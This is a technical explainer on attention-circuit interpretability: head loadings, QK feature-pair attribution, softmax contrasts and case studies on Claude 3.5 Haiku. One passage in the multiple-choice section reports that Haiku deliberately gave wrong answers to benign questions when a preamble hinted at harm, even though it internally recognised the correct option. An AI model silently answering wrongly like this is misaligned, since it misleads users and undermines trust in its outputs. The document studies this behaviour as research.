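Suppose a third feature had changed the head's query and thereby raised the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.5. Without that feature, the target would have received 0.48 less input. The graph has no edge for this effect and attributes the full 0.6 to the source.

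Dunefsky and colleagues also took attention as given in 2024, when they traced features through a head's OV circuit. Taking attention as given does little harm if the interesting computation happens outside the attention patterns. But Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where it made their graphs "essentially useless", including a multiple-choice question and a prompt where the model repeats the name "Sally" after "Aunt".

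The usual interventions would also fail to reveal that a feature acts by redirecting attention. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model, they kept its attention patterns fixed at the values from the unmodified run. They note that an experiment under these conditions is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, since the edge already describes a fixed linear effect. The experiments can still reveal errors in longer chains, where changing one feature should change a second and then a third.

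### Which heads carried an edge?

To explain an attention weight, we first have to know which head it belongs to. We can't tell this from an ordinary edge between two features, because the edge sums every path between them, including paths through several heads in a row.

The number of these paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. If a model has 16 heads in each layer, a vector can go through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives it 17 options at every layer. That makes 17² = 289 sequences over two layers, about 1.4 million over five, and about 2 trillion over ten, not counting the different positions that each head could move the vector to. A backward pass avoids listing every path by adding the options together at each layer. This gives the right total but doesn't keep a record of which heads were involved.

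Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, note that cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem. They let a feature write past several MLP layers, but the attention heads in between still form chains. The team's solution is to put features at enough points in the model that no edge can pass through more than one attention layer. They tried three versions:

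- Multi-token transcoders replace the attention layers with features that can carry information between positions.
- SAEs on the output of each attention layer add features there, alongside the transcoder features for the MLP layers.
- SAEs on the residual stream at every layer provide all the nodes, and edges run only between neighbouring layers.

Kamath and colleagues chose the third. An edge between neighbouring layers has three parts, which come through attention, through the MLP and through the residual connection. The attention part is a sum over the heads in one layer, and each head's term is its head loading:

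loading_h = a_s a_t × (v_t^T O_h V_h v_s) × A_h(p_t, p_s)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target, v_s and v_t are their decoder vectors, and O_h and V_h are the head's output and value matrices. The last factor is the attention weight from the target's position p_t to the source's position p_s.

Suppose a_s is 2 and a_t is 1, and three heads connect the features:

| Head | OV alignment | Attention weight | Loading |
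|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.24 |

The attention part of the edge is 0.72. Head 2 attends to the source most strongly, but head 1 contributes more because its OV circuit is better aligned with the target. To learn why the model moved this information, we should start with head 1's attention score.

The first two versions accumulate reconstruction errors in the residual stream from layer to layer, and Kamath and colleagues found that error nodes came to dominate the attributions. Residual-stream SAEs, which the team used to find out which heads mattered, avoid this accumulation but leave no transcoder to replace the MLP between one SAE and the next. Attributions through MLP layers are then nonlinear again, so researchers must rely on gradients that may hold only for the given prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues had turned to transcoders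 to avoid this problem.

The formula also uses the target's decoder vector where the transcoder formula used its encoder vector. Kamath and colleagues argue that an SAE's encoder is only a tool for inferring activations and doesn't represent any of the model's weights. This is reasonable, but the formula can then attribute one feature's input to another feature that overlaps with it. For example, the earlier pair of features had decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and both were active at strength 1. If a head writes exactly (1, 0), the formula gives that output a loading of 0.8 on the second feature, even though that feature's encoder vector, (0, 1.67), would not respond to it.

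### Are sparse features the right nodes?

Training a dictionary for every layer takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would need about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Researchers accepted using this much compute partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. When Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, they found that fewer than 100 SAE nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

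*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons used the wrong neurons. Earlier studies used the coordinates of the MLP's output, but by that point the layer's second matrix has spread each neuron's activation over many coordinates. The activations before that matrix are a more natural choice, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately.

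A repeat of the subject-verb test on Llama 3.1 8B used 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. Switching from MLP outputs to MLP activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A different attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap to the SAEs. RelP takes gradients in a copy of the model with its nonlinearities frozen.

When the team set all but about 200 of the MLP neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. When they set only those 200 to their average values, the preference nearly disappeared. They ran both tests on the original model, so the results don't depend on the frozen copy being accurate.

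The edges were less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour.

They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons, all with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". Adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of a set of 50 such questions.

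These results conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found neurons much worse than either kind of transcoder. Part of the disagreement is about how Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons. They set every neuron below a threshold to zero, which discards many small contributions, and Arora and colleagues object that they never tried tracing through all the neurons. The two groups also used different tests. Four kinds of simple sentence are a narrow basis for a claim about language models in general. Arora and colleagues also say that their circuits, though small, still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

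Even so, the finding weakens the case for using sparse features by default. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so a graph made of them has no error nodes. Sparse features can still be worth using if they are easier to label, but researchers should show this by comparing them with MLP activations on the task they are studying.

Neurons have another advantage over transcoder features, as circuits C and D show. In both, two heads always write the same information, and a later neuron reads from only one of them, a different one in each circuit. A transcoder learns from recorded MLP inputs and outputs, which are identical in the two circuits, so it would learn the same encoder for both and divide the credit between the heads in the same way. That division would be wrong for at least one circuit. When the neuron is the node, the calculation uses its real input weights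 and identifies the correct head in each circuit.

### Attention is still frozen in 2026 studies

Attention remains unexplained whichever nodes are used. Arora and colleagues use neurons as nodes, but they freeze the attention weights just as transcoder studies do. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to probes, treats attention, normalisation and MLP nonlinearities as constants when it computes edges between cross-layer features.

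Hanna and Ameisen (2026) state in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that their edges are exact given the model's attention patterns and normalisation denominators. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "a" or "an". On prompts where models had wrongly predicted "a", multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved their performance.

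Frozen attention is a small problem for this finding. The planning features were active at the last position of the prompt, where the model also chooses the article, so they can influence that choice without any information moving between positions. Frozen attention is a bigger problem for explaining how "financial records" activated "accountant" in the first place, since that information had to come from earlier positions.

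The limitation is harder to avoid in models that also process images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it with per-layer transcoders and frozen attention patterns. In this model, information about an image can reach the text positions only through attention heads. The graphs can show which features at the image positions contributed to a word, but not why the heads attended to those positions.

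## How can an attention score be split into pairs of features?

Head loadings show which attention head carried an edge, but they take the head's attention weight from the recorded run without explaining it. To explain that weight, we start from the attention score, which depends on two residual stream vectors, one at the destination (the query side) and one at the source (the key side). If we write each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, and we can look for the pairs that made it high or low. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

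### Multiplying out the score

Suppose we have an SAE for the residual stream that the head reads. It splits the vectors at destination t and source s as follows:

x_t = Σ_i z_i(t) d_i + b + e(t)

x_s = Σ_j z_j(s) d_j + b + e(s)

As before, z_i is a feature's activation and d_i is its decoder vector, while b is the decoder bias and e is the reconstruction error. The score is x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_s / √d_head. Each vector has three parts, so multiplying out gives nine kinds of term, which add up to exactly the original score. A pair of features contributes

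z_i(t) × z_j(s) × w_ij, where w_ij = d_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) d_j / √d_head

The interaction weight w_ij does not depend on the prompt. It is essentially the raw score that Liu and Deng computed for every pair of features in a dictionary. The features' activations determine how much the pair contributes to the attention score on a particular prompt.

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed. Doubling one feature's activation doubles the pair's term, and doubling both quadruples it. No choice of features can therefore make the QK circuit strictly linear. By contrast, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, inserted SAEs and transcoders into GPT-2 Small and obtained a graph that was strictly linear for the OV and MLP circuits.

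### What the terms mean

Each feature-feature term pairs a feature at the destination token, on the query side, with a feature at the source token, on the key side. In the "Captain Reyes" example, a surname feature at "Reyes" might interact with a military-title feature at "Captain".

A term that combines the query-side bias with a key-side feature raises the attention score of tokens that have that feature, whatever the destination token contains. Kamath and colleagues found such terms in heads that tend to attend to names.

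The key-side bias is the same vector at every source. In the plain formula above, any term that contains it therefore adds the same amount to every score for a given destination, whether the query side supplies a feature, the bias or the error. The softmax cancels this constant, because adding c to every score multiplies each exponential and their total by e^c. These terms can be large without affecting where the head attends.

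The remaining terms contain a reconstruction error on at least one side. We can measure them but can't say what they represent. The errors also compound because the score is a product of the two sides. If errors make up 20% of what the head reads on each side, the terms without errors account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score.

To rank single features, we add up all the terms that contain a given feature on one side. For query feature i, the sum is

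z_i(t) × (W_Q d_i) · k_s / √d_head

where k_s is the head's complete key vector at the source. A similar formula ranks the key features. Each ranking accounts for the whole score (once we include the totals for the bias and the error), so adding the two rankings together would count everything twice.

### Two positions and one preference

Consider a head with two active query features, f1 at strength 2 and f2 at strength 1. It can attend to position A, where g1 = 3 and g2 = 1, or to position B, where g1 = 3 and g2 = 0. We leave out biases and errors and absorb the division by √d_head into these interaction weights:

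| | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| f2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Multiplying each weight by the two activations gives the terms of both scores.

| Pair | Position A | Position B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1, g1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| f1, g2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| f2, g1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| f2, g2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total score | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The softmax gives A a weight of about 0.60 and B about 0.40. A gets more weight entirely because of g2, whose two terms add up to 0.4. The largest term in A's score, the match between f1 and g1, contributes 3.0 of the 3.7, but it contributes the same 3.0 at B, so it doesn't explain why the head attends more to A.

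The difference between two scores is the right quantity to split, because it determines the ratio of the two attention weights exactly:

ln(weight of A / weight of B) = score(A) − score(B)

This contrast can reverse a feature's apparent role. In A's score alone, f1 contributes a total of 2.6 and f2 contributes 1.1, so f1 appears to be the more important query feature. In the contrast, f1 contributes −0.4 and f2 contributes 0.8, so removing f1 would raise A's weight from 0.60 to 0.69, while removing f2 would lower it to 0.40.

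To explain why the head attended to A, we have to choose another position to compare it with, and the explanation depends on that choice. If we add a position C with neither g1 nor g2, its score is 0, and the weights on A, B and C become about 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01. g1 supplies 3.3 of the 3.7-point difference in score between A and C, but it still contributes nothing to the difference between A and B.

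If the head can attend only to A and B, removing g1 from both leaves their attention weights unchanged. Removing it from A alone cuts A's weight from 0.60 to about 0.05. The second experiment shows that A needed g1 to compete with B, but we could easily misread it as showing that g1 made the head choose A.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that QK attribution explains attention scores but doesn't directly explain the attention pattern. Their method gives the terms at every source position, including negative terms, which is the information needed to contrast one position with another. But they had to look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. A raw score also means little by itself. Liu and Deng found that the average scores between features were negative in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The heads still attend somewhere, because the attention pattern depends only on the differences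 between scores.

We can measure a feature's effect on the attention pattern instead of splitting the score. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) removes a feature from the query side or from all the keys, recomputes the pattern, and takes the KL divergence between the old and new patterns. In our two-position example, this divergence is 0.019 for f1, 0.079 for f2 and 0 for g1, which fits the contrast much better than the score does. The measure accounts for competition, but it doesn't show which features interact or which position gained attention.

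*Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* (2024) builds softmax competition into training instead. Much of the variation in attention scores is among low scores that the softmax turns into weights near zero, and a dictionary trained to reconstruct queries and keys wastes capacity on it. The researchers therefore trained separate query and key dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern in GPT-2 small. With 2,400 features each, these did about as well as 16,000-feature dictionaries trained on reconstruction, although the larger ones had not been carefully tuned.

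### Normalisation and position

The normalisation layer before an attention layer divides each position's vector by a measure of its size, so every feature at a position affects how strongly the head reads the others. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation layer with a linear approximation and transform the feature vectors to match. The terms then add up to the attention score, but the approximation can hide a feature's effect on the score through the size of the vector.

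Suppose position A also has a feature g3 whose interaction weights are all zero, and that g3 makes A's vector 15% longer. Normalisation divides A's score by 1.15, lowering it from 3.7 to about 3.2, and the head now attends slightly more to B. If we hold the divisor at its recorded value, QK attribution gives g3 a contribution of zero, even though removing g3 would make the head attend more to A again. This problem is smaller on the query side, because lengthening the destination's vector shrinks all its scores by the same factor, which flattens the attention pattern but can't change the order of the sources.

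Analyses that use weights alone also can't calculate the divisor, because it depends on the whole vector on a real prompt. Liu and Deng normalise each feature separately instead. Across 128 heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, this hardly changed the feature rankings compared with using no normalisation, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 for keys and 0.90 to 0.98 for queries. They didn't compare either set of rankings with the divisors from actual runs, so this agreement doesn't show that either matches what the model computes on real text.

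Position encodings complicate the interaction weights themselves. Many current models use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key by angles that depend on their positions. The score then contains a rotation R that depends on the distance between them:

score(t, s) = x_t^T W_Q^T R(t − s) W_K x_s / √d_head

With rotary position embeddings, the attention score is still bilinear at any fixed distance, so QK attribution works as before. But each pair of features has a different interaction weight at each distance. For example, in a head with only two dimensions that rotates by 30 degrees per token, two features that align perfectly at distance 0 with a weight of 0.8 have a weight of 0.4 at distance 2, 0 at distance 3 and −0.8 at distance 6. Real heads combine many rotations at different speeds, so the change is usually less abrupt. Terms that contain the key-side bias also vary with distance,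 so they no longer cancel in the softmax and can shift attention toward nearby tokens.

The blog post *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed bilinear core despite rotary encodings and the bias terms in some heads. Biases are easier to handle than rotary encodings. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that we can absorb biases into the weight matrices by adding a coordinate to the stream that always equals 1.

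Older models such as GPT-2 add position vectors to the stream, where an SAE may mix them with meaning. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reduces this problem by first computing the average activation at each position in a large sample of text. It then trains a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs several layers from one shared set of features, on each activation's difference from that average. The score splits into four parts:

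- The average query with the average key gives the head's usual preference over positions, such as a preference for the last few tokens.
- The average query with the specific key shows which tokens attract the head regardless of the destination.
- The specific query with the average key usually changes little from source to source, so it mostly disappears in the softmax.
- The specific query with the specific key contains the interactions between features on this text.

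Only the last part requires a sum over pairs of features. The study leaves normalisation layers for later work.

### The number of pairs

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the dictionary size. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 268 million ordered pairs for each head, and one of 34 million features has more than 10^15. With rotary encodings, each pair has a separate weight for every distance between tokens.

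On a real prompt, only active features contribute to the score. If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 1,000-token prompt has about 500,000 pairs of positions, so the head has about 5 billion feature pairs in total.

Researchers can avoid computing most of the pairs. The formula for ranking single features uses the head's complete key vector, so it needs no sum over pairs, and researchers can then expand only the highest-ranked features into pairs. Kamath and colleagues start from an edge in the attribution graph and use its head loadings to choose which heads to inspect at that pair of positions. This saves a lot of work, but it steers the analysis towards the source that the head used. Comparing that source with B also requires the terms at B, and a pruned graph may have no edge from B.

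### How sparse are the interactions?

The quadratic growth in the number of pairs would matter much less if a few pairs accounted for most of each head's behaviour. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives some reason to think this may be true. It used a crosscoder with 1,536 features to study TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Among the features active at two positions in an example text, one pair had a much stronger interaction weight than all the others, after adjusting for each feature's typical activation. The paper describes the interactions as "quite sparse".

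This evidence is thin because the study doesn't report how many pairs are needed to reproduce an attention pattern, and the model is tiny by current standards. The dominant pair might also resemble f1 and g1, contributing just as much at the positions that the head ignored. Subtracting the average activation removes what is typical of a position across many texts, but not what two positions in the same text share.

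The GPT-2 project comes closer to testing whether a small fraction of feature pairs can reproduce the attention pattern. Its two dictionaries and 12 heads give about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The researchers trained a mask to remove combinations that didn't help reproduce the pattern. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000, and the reconstructed patterns still looked accurate.

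However, 80% to 95% of the features in both dictionaries were dead, meaning they no longer activated. A pair with a dead feature contributes nothing, so the mask can remove it without affecting the attention score. Only 4% of pairs involve two live features if 80% of both dictionaries are dead, and only 0.25% do if 95% are dead. The mask therefore kept about 1% to 30% of the pairs that could have mattered, which is much less sparse than the headline figure suggests. The method also must start with the full table of pairs, and *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary* acknowledges that this could prevent it from scaling.

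Liu and Deng's results suggest that features act as query specialists or key hubs only in certain heads. Each head had few such features on average, but many features played one of these roles in at least one head. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Kamath and colleagues found that several independent kinds of feature pair contributed to a single score, and they call even that account a "dramatic oversimplification".

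Sparse interactions may still be hard to interpret. An exploratory analysis of Gemma-2-2B tabulated the strongest connections through the heads of one middle layer, using only the weights of the model and its SAEs. The OV tables were generally easier to interpret than the QK tables. In one head, an OV connection let a feature for scientific studies promote a feature for completed actions, which fits the way scientists write up their results. In another OV connection, a feature for mathematical constants suppressed a feature for social equity, perhaps to separate the mathematical sense of "equality" from the social one.

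The QK table for the same head was much harder to interpret. A single query feature, labelled as numerical patterns in lists, appeared in 14 of the 31 strongest connections, paired with features as different as the Hall of Fame and punctuation. The analyst suspected that the normalisation layer's coefficients inflated features like this one. Some OV connections made no sense either, and the automatic labels were often poor. The calculation ignored rotary encodings and the MLP layer between the two SAEs. It also used no text, so many of the listed pairs may never occur together.

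QK tables are probably also harder to interpret than OV tables for a more basic reason. An OV connection shows what a head adds when it attends to a feature, and we can understand that on its own. A QK connection only changes an attention score, and the effect of that change depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

A list of pairs can also make a simple comparison look complicated. In another head of the same layer, a feature for conditional phrases and a feature for performance metrics each had a positive interaction weight with itself (0.328 and 0.322) and negative weights with the other (−0.327 and −0.324). We would expect this pattern if the head made only one comparison, along a direction on which one feature is positive and the other negative. Whether a head's interactions look sparse therefore depends partly on the features we use to describe them. This is one reason to look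 for query-key directions without an SAE, as *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does.

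## What have feature-pair attributions found in language models?

Researchers at Anthropic developed QK attribution and have published a handful of case studies with it, all on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight production model (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). The researchers chose the prompts and attention heads themselves, so the results show what the method can explain but don't measure how often it succeeds. Some of the cases test mechanisms that the researchers had suspected from graphs with frozen attention but couldn't confirm.

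### "Aunt Sally"

Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The frozen-attention graph has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". The model repeated the name because it attended to it, but we still don't know why it attended there rather than to some other word.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find the small set of heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The QK circuits of these heads combine two heuristics, one that favors any name and one that favors the names of aunts and uncles. The second depends on a "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally". Because many people named Sally are not aunts, information from the first "Aunt" must have reached that position earlier.

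Most of the graph's many edges between the first "Aunt" and the first "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. One group of heads carries nearly all the strong edges. These heads' attention scores come mostly from one kind of feature pair, a "first name" feature on the query side and a "title preceding name" feature on the key side. The "title preceding name" feature is active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr."

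This is the two-step induction mechanism, in which an earlier head writes information that a later head's keys use, but here both steps depend on kinds of words. A textbook previous-token head attends one step back whatever the words are, while these heads attend to a title because the current word is a first name. They resemble circuit A in the "Captain Reyes" example, but we expect them to respond less to "the captain said", where no first name follows the title.

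To test the later step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to these heads' QK circuits, so the heads could still copy everything at "Sally" if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is a much stronger test than changing features with the attention patterns frozen, because the prediction could have failed.

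The researchers suspect they had to steer so many heads because later heads compensate. If one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head may start attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect.

It is hard to measure what an attention head contributes when other heads compensate for its removal. Suppose head 1 adds 3 to the logit for "Sally", and head 2 adds 2.5 but only when head 1 is inactive. Removing head 1 lowers the logit by 0.5, so head 1 looks unimportant. If we freeze head 2's attention pattern first, removing head 1 lowers the logit by 3. Both measurements are correct, but only the first includes head 2's compensation. An attribution graph of the original run would leave out head 2's backup role, because head 2 wasn't attending to "Sally" in that run.

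This account does not yet include position. If the text had also mentioned "Mr. Brown" before "Aunt Sally", the "title preceding name" feature would be active at both "Mr." and "Aunt". The feature pair that explains the attention score would then add a similar amount at both words, and the softmax would largely cancel that shared amount. Something else has to make "Sally" attend to the nearer title. Kamath and colleagues expect positional information to matter here and leave it for future work.

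They also tried a version with a two-word name, in which Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Two kinds of pair contribute strongly to the score. A "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides interact with each other. The cross terms are weak. With made-up weights of 1 for the strong pairs, the table looks like this:

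| Query feature | Key: "token after Mary" | Key: "name of aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1 | 0 |
| "name of aunt/uncle" | 0 | 1 |

A head that compared the two positions along only one direction could not produce this table. Each weight would be a product u_i v_j, with one number for the query feature and one for the key feature. The two 1s would require all four numbers to be nonzero, which would make the cross terms nonzero too. The head must therefore make at least two separate comparisons, which means the matrix has rank 2 or more.

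The two comparisons probably have different effects. The first "Mary" is also part of an aunt's name, so the aunt pair may well raise the scores of both that "Mary" and "Sue". If so, the head prefers "Sue" because of the "token after Mary" feature.

### The French antonym

When a French sentence asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). The frozen-attention graph showed edges from features for smallness to features for largeness. The team guessed that "opposite heads" were inverting the meaning, but the graph could not show whether this was true or why such heads would act on this prompt.

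Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to find that a limited set of heads carries the small-to-large edges. "Opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side both contribute to these heads' attention scores. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side weakened the prediction of "grand", and the model began to predict "petit" itself and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

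So the request for an opposite helps direct the heads' attention, but the experiments don't explain how the heads' OV circuits turn small into large. Smaller open models provide some evidence on this. *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models* used 54 pairs of English words and multiplied each word's early-layer vector by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. The best head in Pythia-1b ranked the correct opposite first for just over 60% of the words. Visual inspection identified a head of this kind in 11 of the 13 models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 3 billion parameters.

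The largest eigenvalues of these OV matrices tended to be negative real numbers, which suggests a simple mechanism. Suppose one coordinate means "about size" and another is +1 for large and −1 for small, so that "small" is (1, −1). A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second turns "small" into (1, 1), which is "large". Attempts to isolate and manipulate the flipped directions were inconclusive. Ablation gave mixed support, since the best-scoring head had the largest effect on antonym prediction in two of the four models tested.

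The small models' weights show what a head would do to an adjective if it attended to one, and the Haiku experiments show part of why a head attends to an adjective. Nobody has yet shown that Haiku's heads flip signs in this way.

### Choosing option B

In the multiple-choice case, Haiku has to choose when World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". The frozen-attention graph connects "B" features on the option's label to the output "B", either directly or through features for saying "B". A graph for a wrong answer could look much the same with another letter. As Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had pointed out in *Progress on Attention*, the interesting part of the task is choosing which answer to attend to.

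Kamath and colleagues traced the choice to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. These features raise the attention score by interacting with the query-side bias, which makes the heads attend more to correct answers in any context. They raise it further by interacting with query features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

The researchers tested this by steering the "correct answer" features on the key side. In one experiment they suppressed these features on option B, and in two others they also added them to option A or option C. They regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as validating the mechanism. They always steered a whole span, from the start of one option's content to the start of the next option's, so the experiments don't show which token in the span matters most.

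The researchers mostly do not know what activates the "correct answer" features. The graph suggests that these features combine features for 1945 as the end of the war, on the same token, with features for the end of the war in the question. Error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers could not trace those inputs further. They therefore explained how Haiku selects an option it has marked as correct, but not how it determines which option to mark.

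A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested these heads on 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The model therefore seems to have still recognised the right answers, but that feature direction alone does not explain why it gave so many wrong ones.

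The explanation appears to lie in the attention scores. The usual pair still raised the score of the correct option, but a second pair counteracted it. In that pair, a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side interacted negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, even when the researchers suppressed it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer heads.

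The reverse experiment was less successful. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. Adding it to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer more layers, starting earlier in the model. Part of the reconstruction error also interacted with the refusal feature in ways they could not characterise.

An outside researcher disputes how much a "correct answer" feature can explain about how models answer multiple-choice questions. *Correct Answer Features Cannot Explain Multiple Choice* notes that a token can't carry information about text that comes after it, so if the options come before the question, the model can't mark any of them as correct while reading them. Some Llama 3 models still do well on such prompts. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, answered 91.8% of a set of easy questions correctly with the options first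 and 98.6% with the question first.

The author then listed the heads that accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer, for three combinations of model and question type. The lists for the two prompt orders were nearly identical, and the top heads ranked the same in both. This suggests that the models use a similar mechanism for both prompt orders. Such a mechanism could not be a "correct answer" feature on the options.

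However, two prompts can use the same heads for different reasons. A head's score is a sum over many feature pairs, so the head might match a "correct answer" feature when the question comes first, and match the question's content with an option's when the question comes last. A list of heads doesn't show whether the prompts share one mechanism or use two, and the author acknowledges that the heads might overlap in this way. QK attributions for both prompt orders in the same model would help settle whether the mechanism is shared. For now, the Haiku result is good evidence only about prompts with the question first.

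### Checking an answer without computing it

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and then compare this with the stated colour, but they did not find clear evidence that it does.

In the frozen-attention graphs, the "Yes" came from a "correct answer" feature, which received input from a feature for plausible properties of things. The "No" came from a feature for false statements about equalities, which received input from a feature for discordant statements. Both paths traced back to the word "banana", where the inputs were "banana" features and generic noun features. These features varied somewhat between the two prompts, but the differences did not explain why one prompt activated the "plausible" feature and the other activated the "discordant"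 feature.

Head loadings showed that one set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow prompt, while another set, the discordance heads, carried it in the red one. In both sets, the attention scores depended on colour features at the stated colour (the query side) and banana features at "banana" (the key side). Yellow with banana raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and red with banana did the opposite.

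Made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that a matching pair gives "banana" a score of 2 in a concordance head and −2 in a discordance head, that a mismatch reverses the signs, and that the only other position has a score of 0. The attention weights on "banana" are then:

| Stated colour | Concordance head | Discordance head |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Red | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Both heads can read the same banana features, but the concordance head's OV circuit turns them into "plausible property" and the discordance head's into "discordant statement". Which head attends therefore encodes whether the colour fits, and freezing the attention patterns hides this information.

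The researchers tested this account on the yellow prompt by suppressing one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature in the input to the heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths. In further experiments, scaling the output of a single head of either kind was enough to change the answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect.

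The researchers had to steer the concordance heads more strongly to change "No" to "Yes" than they had to steer the discordance heads to change "Yes" to "No". They suggest that each concordance head may check a different aspect of a statement, so that the model needs several of them to agree before it answers "Yes", while a single clear mismatch is enough for a "No". Similarly, people can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the product. The difference in steering strength doesn't establish this explanation.

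The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. The concordance heads attend more strongly from "23" to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads do so when it is wrong. The attributions point to query-side features for numbers spaced 5 apart. These interact with features for "5" or "6" at the second number, with the signs we would expect from the banana case. Again, the researchers saw no clear evidence that the model first computes the correct total and then compares it with 23.

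The phrase "without computing the answer" needs qualifying, because the model must already have related 23 to 18 to activate a feature for an interval of 5 at "23". The model may be recognizing a familiar sequence (18, 23, 28) rather than adding, but this step is still a large part of finding the answer, and the QK attribution covers only what happens afterward. The evidence for the addition case is also limited to attention patterns and attributions, whereas an intervention supports the banana case.

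The eigenvalues of the combined query-key matrix provide evidence that does not depend on the learned features. They are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, a query and a key that share a direction raise the attention score if the eigenvalue is positive and lower it if the eigenvalue is negative. Kamath and colleagues note that other researchers used a different method to find heads that check consistency in open models. It remains unclear which properties the concordance and discordance heads can check, and which part of the information at "banana" their OV circuits use.

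### A head that matches rhymes

So far the analysis has started from a prompt and worked towards the heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an interactive tool, instead starts from one attention head and shows what that head does across many texts. It can also split the head's attention score and its output into pairs of features from a crosscoder with 10 million features.

One attention head in Haiku performs a kind of induction on poetry. When a line ends in "gleam", the head attends from that word to the line break after "dream". A literal induction head would have nothing to match, because "gleam" has not appeared earlier.

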